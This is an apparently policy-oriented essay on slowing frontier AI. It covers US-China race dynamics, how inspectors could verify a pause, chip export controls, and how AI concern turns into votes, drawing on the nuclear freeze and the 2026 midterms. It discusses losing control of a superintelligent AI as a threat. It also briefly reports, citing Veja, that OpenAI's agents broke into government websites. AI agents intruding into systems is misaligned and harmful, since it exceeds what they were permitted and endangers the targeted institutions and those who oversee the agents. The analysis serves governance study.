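In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches humans across the board. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind such proposals. One is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that a race would be extremely dangerous for three reasons:

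1. A rival that expects to become defenceless has a reason to strike first, for example by attacking data centres before the AI is ready. It might hold back if it believed it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and neither side could count on winning.
2. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. It would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest.
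3. Even an AI under control would give whoever ran it enormous power at home. An American project could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

If so, the two states are in an assurance game.

This is a good reply to someone who holds both assumptions, but it is less persuasive to a government that expects AI to improve its economy and army gradually. Katzke and Futerman say that rivals could then keep up with one another, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. But such a government might still push its companies to go faster for ordinary commercial and military reasons, even if it doesn't think it is racing to superintelligence.

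Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Suppose two equal states face the choice in Roussel and colleagues' model, but one rates the harm from losing control at 3 and the other at 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would pause alongside a cautious rival, but it would pause alone only if it rated the harm at 8.9 or higher, so it races too.

It is hard to convince a rival that the danger is real, because a state that only wanted to get ahead would give the same warnings. It is also unclear which government is less worried. According to The New Indian Express, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but much of their evidence comes from open letters, American polls, and policies in Washington and London. That evidence doesn't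 show how China's leaders weigh the danger against the risk of falling behind.

### What could inspectors see?

States that trust each other's motives still need to know whether they are all keeping their word. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines verification as the ability to detect when a state breaks an agreement, ideally with early and reliable warning.

Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Large data centres take up a lot of space and use a lot of electricity, so satellite images and power records can help to find them. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so sales are easier to track. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of calculations in a training run and track chips to enforce the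 limit.

Inspectors can estimate the most computing a country could put into training in a given time by counting its chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about a month for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in several American laws. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months, which gives inspectors longer to find it.

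Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. A data centre that trains a new model can look much the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training producing answers. Inspectors also can't count improvements in algorithms.

Inspectors could learn more from inside data centres. The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement called Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only at audited sites. But an inspector who can tell what a computation is for may also learn how to copy it, so each side might want to inspect the other's data centres without opening its own. Gan cites research suggesting that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed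 to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, conditions in which verification has worked before. This may be true of a secret military programme, but today's frontier developers sell their most capable models to the public and train the next ones on chips similar to those that run the current ones.

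*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends combining several incomplete verification methods, so no single one has to be perfect. If chip records, power data and informants each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a hidden project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66%. The methods still depend on governments being willing to let them work.

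### What nuclear treaties limited

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Both superpowers kept testing underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the arms race.

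The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that froze each side's number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries kept fitting several to a single missile.

Developers could work around an AI treaty, as the nuclear powers worked around limits on their weapons. If the treaty banned only the largest training runs, developers might do more with smaller ones, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. If it capped the number of chips, they would try to get more out of each chip, as the superpowers did when they put more warheads on each missile. Either treaty could still help by making progress slower and more expensive, but governments would have to revise the limits as algorithms improved.

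Amodei has suggested SALT as the model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but no instrument measures how fast AI is improving itself. Amodei accepts that developers might find ways around limits on inputs such as computing power. A speed limit may be harder to check than a complete pause, because inspectors would have to measure the pace of research, not just whether it was happening.

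### Why time works against an agreement

A country that has paused AI development may have only months to respond if its rival secretly starts again. It may therefore need to detect violations faster than a nuclear power with thousands of warheads, which is in little danger if it takes a while to discover that its rival has built a few extra missiles.

In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI during the pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so after two years they have 16 times as much. If the trailing country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it cheated after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

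Gan uses a simple game to work out how likely inspectors must be to catch cheating in order to deter it. Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If the other side catches the cheating in time, both go back to racing. If the probability of being caught is *p*, a country that cheats can therefore expect 3.2 − 2.2*p* points, which is no better than keeping the agreement once *p* reaches about 32%.

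When the follower needs 12 months to catch up, inspectors can achieve this even if they take 31 months on average to find a violation. When the follower needs only 5.7 months, inspectors have to work about twice as fast, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 points from cooperation and won't spend more than that on inspections. In Gan's main example, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause.

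| Change to Gan's main example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't start |

Similar countries find it harder to reach an agreement because each has less time to respond. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. With Gan's main figures, these two countries could not start an agreement, but they could if inspections cost half as much.

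Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so the dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last. In the game, overtaking the paused leader also counts as a decisive success. But in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. So the deadline matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack.

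When a race is very dangerous, the threat to resume racing can also be hard to believe. If racing meant an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would be better off staying paused, and the rival would know this. Gan calculates that the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research.

Based on the model, governments could agree to stricter inspections over time or fix an early date for restarting. They could also address the cause of the problem by limiting the growth of computing power. Gan takes that growth as given, but finds that the agreement lasts only 10.9 months if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, so slower growth should make it last longer. Governments would also benefit from developing inspection methods before a pause, since they may not have time during one.

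### Where diplomacy stands

The third step in Amodei's plan is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". According to The New Indian Express, he describes four levels of cooperation with China. The first is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is the speed limit on self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause.

The lowest level requires the least from each side. Neither government gains much if terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon, so each has reason to prevent it even without trusting the other. At the higher levels, both must give up progress they want, so the quality of verification matters far more.

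The first response in China was hostile. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described the essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wants to slow AI down without letting China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A Chinese official might reasonably see his call to slow down as a request to stay behind.

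But the Chinese government was willing to talk. On 24 September its commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during recent trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited the United States that week, he and Trump agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was to take place in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

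On 10 November, Scott Bessent said that the US and China expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that he expected Trump and Xi's next meeting to advance the dialogue. He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

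Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence when they met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear what the guardrails require, and whether this conversation was the round due in November or officials held a separate one. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day.

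The two leaders' public remarks give little reason to expect strict limits soon. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. But according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

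Xi's support for cooperation does not prove he would accept a pause. The same report says he has promoted open-source AI and help for developing countries, which would spread the technology faster. A country that is behind also has more to gain from sharing than the country that is ahead.

An incident channel is still useful. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Australian and American government websites, according to Veja. If similar agents attacked a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick warning could prevent that dangerous mistake, and neither country would have to slow down to provide it. Regular contact might also help each side judge how seriously the other takes the danger, which matters a great deal in an assurance game. But the channel won't show whether either country is secretly training a stronger model.

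### Do chip controls help or hinder a deal?

Anthropic has long argued for keeping advanced chips from China. Testifying to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could help China catch up. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens.

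Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in international talks. Gan's model supports the first point, though the effect is modest. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25%, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, lengthens the time it needs to catch a paused leader from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's ideas lengthens that time to 14.9 months, so protecting research secrets better might do more than chip controls.

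In Roussel and colleagues' model, the further behind a state is, the less willing it is to pause. Equal states can pause together once the harm from losing control reaches 1.6 on the model's scale, but a follower with a 12% chance of winning keeps racing until the harm reaches 3.6. The New Indian Express concludes that greater fear of catastrophe, not fewer chips, makes the follower stop racing. This is right about the follower's incentives, but having fewer chips also makes the follower less likely to win with unsafe AI, so chip controls can reduce the danger from a race even if they don't persuade anyone to stop.

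Together, the two models imply that a wider gap between leader and follower gives the leader more time to detect cheating but gives the follower less reason to sign. By widening the gap, chip controls could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach.

An agreement may depend largely on whether the United States is willing to relax its export controls. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to severely restrict trade unless China agrees to a deal that slows both countries. The threat works only if China can avoid the punishment by cooperating. If it expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to offer anything in return. Washington has also weakened the threat by approving sales of advanced chips without publicly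 asking for restraint in AI development.

Controls also have political drawbacks. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci warns that centring the argument on the Chinese threat makes it harder for Western governments to compromise. He suggests emphasising what both sides stand to lose, as negotiators could in the Cold War. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a belief that whoever builds human-level AI first wins. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this is the belief that makes a pause hardest.

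Restrictions on chip exports may make a slowdown harder to verify in the long run. If China buys foreign chips, inspectors can start from the seller's records. If restrictions push China to make more of its own chips, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories to count them. One possible bargain would let China buy a limited number of chips that inspectors could track, in return for limits on AI training in both countries.

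Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit, BigGo Finance reported, and the leaders still agreed on their minimum guardrails. The restrictions evidently didn't prevent talks. But the guardrails were undefined and required little of either side, so the agreement doesn't show whether China would accept real limits while the restrictions remain.

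## When does a policy concern start to decide votes?

Whether a democratic government restrains AI depends partly on whether its politicians expect to gain or lose votes over it. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but a person can believe this and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue affects a voter's choice, as distinct from the voter's opinion on it.

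*The American Voter* (1960), by Angus Campbell and three colleagues at the University of Michigan, set out three conditions for an issue to affect someone's vote. The person must know about the issue and have an opinion on it, care about it, and believe that one party is closer to their view than the other. On the issues that Campbell and his colleagues asked about in the 1950s, at most about a third of people met all three conditions.

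Later theories explain how an issue comes to meet these conditions and why it may stop. John Petrocik argued in 1996 that parties "own" issues, because voters trust a party more on problems it has a reputation for solving. Candidates therefore try to make an election about the issues their party owns and may have little reason to mention one that neither party owns.

Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972. A dramatic event alarms the public, who at first expect a quick solution. Then people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They become discouraged or bored, and news coverage shifts to other issues, often with the problem unsolved.

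According to John Kingdon's 1984 idea of a policy window, a law becomes possible when a problem has the public's attention, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the people in power are willing to act. These conditions rarely coincide for long, so advocates who start drafting a bill after an accident may finish too late.

### Why 5% can beat 70%

Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two candidates, Adams, who promises strict safety rules for AI, and Brown, who promises to block them. Of these voters, 700 like the rules, 250 have no view, and 50 hate them, perhaps because they work at a data centre that might close. If AI never came up, each group would split evenly between the candidates.

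Only 14 of the 700 supporters (2%) care enough about the rules to change their vote. Half of them were already going to vote for Adams, so she gains seven votes. Among the 50 opponents, 40 (80%) would change their vote. Half of them had planned to vote for Adams, so she loses 20 votes. Brown wins by 513 votes to 487, although 70% of voters agreed with Adams.

To break even, Adams would need about 6% of the supporters to care that much, instead of 2%. Nobody would have to change their mind about AI. But if Brown had promised the same rules, the issue would have changed no votes, however strongly people felt, because it would have given them no reason to prefer either candidate.

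### What Americans told pollsters before the election

Public support for slowing AI development predates most of the current alarm. In a July 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023).

In 2026, several pollsters asked about the speed of AI development. The table compares Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a May survey reported by YouGov (2026), a July YouGov survey, and a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago. The AP-NORC figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

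| Poll of US adults, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | Not reported | 2% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The questions differed slightly, and 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure while AP-NORC recorded almost no unsure respondents, so small differences in the results mean little. But opinion seems to have been fairly stable.

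Some pollsters mention that safety may slow AI development. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents to that year's Axios Harris poll said companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

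Support for safety may be weaker than these majorities suggest. In Gallup's survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety and a lead in AI, and we can't tell from the poll which they would give up if they had to choose. Respondents can also agree with a safety measure without giving anything up. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for making companies publish their safety tests and 80% for letting the government block an AI system found to pose a risk. Politicians can learn from these results that safety rules are popular, but not whether they would change anyone's vote.

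### What could turn concern into votes

A visible incident can make people aware of a danger they had never thought about. The attack on Hugging Face in July was a good test of this, but the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was no higher in late July than in February. Most people may not have heard about the attack yet, or may already have thought AI was moving too fast.

The incident seems to have affected a small number of people who already cared more than it affected others. PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, said that its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that they reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A poll that asks only whether AI is moving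 too fast would miss this change, because someone who starts volunteering gives the same answer as before. But 681 people spread over 17 countries could not decide a national election.

People also care more about harm that feels near. In August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would be "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters leaned towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. In September 2026, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

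One AP-NORC respondent, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was that he might lose his job. He could easily picture self-driving trucks on the motorway near his home. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but said there was nothing he could do about where AI was heading.

Worry about jobs could help politicians who want to restrain AI, but it might not produce safety rules. A candidate could win votes by promising to retrain workers or keep a data centre out of town, without ever mentioning the risk of losing control of AI. Laws on retraining or data centre sites would do little to stop a developer from skipping tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

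Before the election, there was mostly no clear difference between the parties on AI. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, so a majority saw no advantage for either side. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half said their own was better equipped to handle AI. In Petrocik's terms, neither party owned the issue. A year earlier, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) had described the worry as widespread but "without an anchor in one party".

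There are signs that the gap between the parties was growing. In the YouGov survey of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late July the gap had grown from five points to 12, and AP-NORC's September poll found about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying so. Some of this growth could come from comparing different pollsters, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, found that views of AI did not closely follow party. If the gap is real, AI might start to influence more votes, but a safety bill might also find it harder to attract Republican support.

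Voters need to trust whoever warns them about the danger, because few can judge it themselves. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. Yet many of the best-known warnings come from the heads of AI companies. A voter who distrusts them might see a warning as advertising, or as a request for protection from competitors.

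Trust also affects whether people think a vote would achieve anything. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports a January 2026 Fox News poll in which 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate AI technology". When another Fox poll asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, voters split between the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), though eight in ten wanted a careful approach (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Someone who wants AI restrained but expects Congress to fail has little reason to choose a member of Congress for their position on AI.

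Some of this distrust may depend on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. A change of government might therefore restore some of their confidence without any change in what regulators can do.

Organised groups can make politicians notice a mildly held view by telling supporters how each candidate has voted and getting them to turn out. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, helped bring together labour unions, faith groups and conservatives such as Steve Bannon behind 34 principles for AI. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* also reports that the institute was spending $8 million on advertising in five states. A coalition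 like this gives people on the left and right a messenger they already trust. It is less useful for setting the parties apart, since its members support both.

The groups' demands may also go further than most voters want. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They still preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. So a group that campaigns for a ban may have many supporters when the alternative is no regulation, but lose many of them if Congress offers safety standards as a compromise.

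People find it easier to vote on a problem when they know whom to blame. In a May poll of Americans by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power" and 78% said to "replace human workers with AI", though 71% also said to "make scientific and medical advancements". Chief executives aren't on the ballot, so anger at one doesn't decide an election unless voters connect him with a politician who protected him.

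In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which makes him the obvious person for voters to blame. But he was not on the ballot in November 2026, and many who disapproved would have voted against his party anyway. A Republican who supported safety rules could also truthfully claim to disagree with the president on the issue.

### Evidence from other countries

A 17-country study by the accounting firm KPMG, published in February 2023, found that 71% of people thought AI regulation was necessary, Axios reported. Confidence that governments could regulate AI ranged from 45% in Britain, 47% in Japan and 49% in the United States to 70% in India and 86% in China. The study is old by the standards of AI, but it suggests that Americans are not unusual among people in rich democracies in wanting AI regulated while doubting that their government can do it.

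British politicians have begun to respond to the more recent alarm. According to Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, with support from several parties. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such bans. Support from several parties might help the bill pass, but it gives voters no reason to choose one of those parties over another.

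None of this shows that AI has decided votes abroad. But electoral systems affect how much an intense minority can achieve. In March 1983, during protests against new American missiles in Europe, the West German Greens won 5.6% of the vote and entered the national parliament for the first time. In the United States, where each district elects only the candidate with the most votes, a party with 5% support everywhere would win no seats. An intense minority there has to work through one of the two large parties, or persuade both that it could decide a close race.

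### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s is perhaps the closest American precedent for a popular demand to slow a dangerous technology. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking only the United States to stop. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them most Americans would agree if they asked both sides.

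In 1982 voters in ten states and 37 cities and counties considered a nuclear weapons freeze. It won in every state except Arizona and in all but three of the local votes. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) reported that the votes covered about a third of the American electorate and that more than 11 million people voted in favour. Support reached 76% in Wisconsin and 66% in New Jersey. Five national polls the following year averaged 72% in favour and 20% against.

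But supporters gave up very little by voting yes. The Wisconsin question, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*, only asked a state official to tell the president and Congress what the people wanted. Voters also didn't have to choose between the freeze and a favourite politician. When campaigners first put the question to voters in western Massachusetts in November 1980, it won in 59 of 62 towns. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026) notes that the same districts voted for Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear build-up, for president.

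The freeze did become salient for a while. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. In a Gallup survey that began days later, 24% named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, nearly four times the share in July and more than named any other problem. But the election was 11 months away, and Wittner writes that media coverage fell rapidly after 1983, much as Downs would have predicted.

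The Democrats put the nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it. Reagan beat him by 525 electoral votes to 13. That autumn the American National Election Studies asked people to name the country's most important problems. According to its *Overview of the 1984 National Election Studies*, the two most common answers were government spending, at 36%, and unemployment, at 29%, while 16% mentioned disarmament and 12% nuclear war.

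In an exit poll reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* (1984), 16% of voters had the freeze on their minds, and two thirds of them chose Mondale. He won about 41% of the national vote, so he must have won only about 36% of the other voters. If the freeze explained the whole difference, it added about five points to his total. He would have needed nine more to draw level with Reagan. The true effect was probably much smaller, because many people who cared about the freeze would have voted Democratic without it.

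Reagan also had intense supporters on the other side of the argument. In the same exit poll, 18% of his voters, or about 11% of all voters, called his enthusiasm for military strength crucial. That is roughly as many as the freeze-minded voters who chose Mondale. The two questions may not have measured the same strength of feeling, but the freeze, despite its 72% support, evidently did not bring a large advantage among people who voted on that subject.

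Randy Kehler, who led the nuclear freeze campaign, later regretted working with politicians who had backed the freeze mainly because they disliked Reagan. The alliance gave voters the clear party difference that issue voting requires. But it also turned a bipartisan cause into a Democratic one, and Mondale's defeat then looked like a rejection of the freeze.

### What the campaign changed anyway

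The two countries never negotiated a freeze, but the movement worried the government long before the election. The House of Representatives passed a symbolic freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 votes to 149, though the Senate rejected a similar one. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, recalled treating the movement as "a serious partisan political threat that could affect the election". He organised officials from several departments to argue against it around the country. Politicians may respond to a movement because they fear losing votes, even if they never lose them.

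Reagan also changed how he spoke about nuclear war. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began to say that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he told protesters, "I'm with you." This probably made it harder for Mondale to offer a clear alternative, because voters who feared nuclear war could believe that both candidates wanted to prevent it. The voluntary White House accord on AI might have a similar effect, since a Republican can cite it as proof that his party takes safety seriously.

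In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their medium-range missiles, and they later made deep cuts in their long-range weapons. Wittner, a historian sympathetic to the movement, gives it much of the credit. He points out that Reagan told his secretary of state in the autumn of 1983 that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. He also notes that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985, drew on the ideas of Western peace groups.

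Conservatives believe that Reagan's build-up brought the Soviet Union to the table. Reagan himself argued that a freeze would have locked the United States into an inferior position. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Gorbachev's rise and the weak Soviet economy would also have mattered without any American protests. It is easier to argue that the movement influenced Reagan's language than that it influenced the treaties, because his language changed within weeks of the resolution, while the treaties came years later, with a different Soviet leader.

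### A freeze for AI

Some AI campaigners now want to repeat the freeze. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that started in August 2026, called a national walkout on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its partners included National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. In the first week of December it launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign and costing at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws.

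Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* starts with harms that feel near. It builds on anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children, and adds a legal barrier against catastrophic risk later. The group wants to make AI an issue "nobody can dodge" in the 2028 elections. Starting with these concerns could build a larger coalition than fear of extinction would, though some members might lose interest once they had won cheaper electricity.

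Critics doubt that the movement is grassroots. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week, names no donors and has links to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Paying organisers doesn't make a movement fake, since labour unions and political parties do it too. But a group that asks voters to distrust powerful companies will find it harder to win voters' trust if it keeps its funding secret.

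Foreign competition could be a bigger weakness. Forsberg expected her nuclear freeze to be popular because it bound both superpowers. In the CBS poll of September 2026, very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. If an AI freeze applied only to American companies, opponents could use those beliefs against it, as Reagan did when he said a nuclear freeze would leave the country open to blackmail. Campaigners would be in a stronger position if they asked for a halt that also bound China, but Congress cannot achieve that by passing a law.

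There may also be less time than there was in the 1980s. Five years passed between the referendums of 1982 and the first treaty that cut nuclear arsenals. Irreplaceable is hoping for binding rules by January 2030, just over three years after its launch. Amodei has warned that AI agents might be able to do enormous damage within a year. A movement waiting for the next presidential election would have to hope he is wrong, or frighten politicians into acting before it has won them any votes.

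## What did the 2026 US midterm elections show about AI?

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. But some of that 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs, not AI safety.

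### What does the 56% measure?

NBC, which published the figure, shared its survey with six other news organisations. According to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, the research firm SSRS planned to interview about 75,000 voters before election day and another 25,000 at polling places. With so many interviews, chance errors should be small, but the wording of the question is a bigger problem.

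News outlets disagree about what the question covered. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes its subject as "AI and data centers", Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". If one question covered both AI and data centres, a voter angry about a noisy data centre and a voter afraid of losing control of AI could have given the same answer, so the share who cared about AI itself may be well below 56%.

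Voters could also call as many issues "major" as they liked. The table compares AI with other issues voters rated this way, combining figures from Nazzaro and Frazin, CBS News (2026), Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) and a post quoted in Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026).

| Issue | Crucial | Crucial or major |
|---|---|---|
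| Government corruption | More than half | About 90% |
| Cost of living | Slightly fewer than for corruption | About 90% |
| Iran war | Not reported | 74% |
| AI and data centres | 23% | 56% |

AI comes last of the four, and fewer than half as many voters called it crucial as said this about corruption.

AI gets even less weight in polls that make people choose a single issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 48% of registered voters chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That leaves at most 13% for AI and everything else. CNN's version of the question probably didn't include AI as an option, since the six answers listed in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) add up to 100% without it.

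The best measure of concern about AI itself is a survey published in October. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, between gun policy and the size of the federal government. It was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% of those who preferred Republicans.

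In a separate question about data centres, Pew Research Center also found that 43% of voters strongly disliked political leaders who supported building them nearby, while only 3% strongly liked such leaders. A candidate who opposes a local data centre therefore risks much less backlash than one who backed the nuclear freeze, which had many intense opponents.

NDTV Profit reported that two thirds of voters in the exit poll also said AI would do society more harm than good. This shows that AI is unpopular, but it doesn't show what harm voters expected or whether their view of AI affected their vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, but most of those who did still voted for Republican candidates.

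### Why did people reject data centres?

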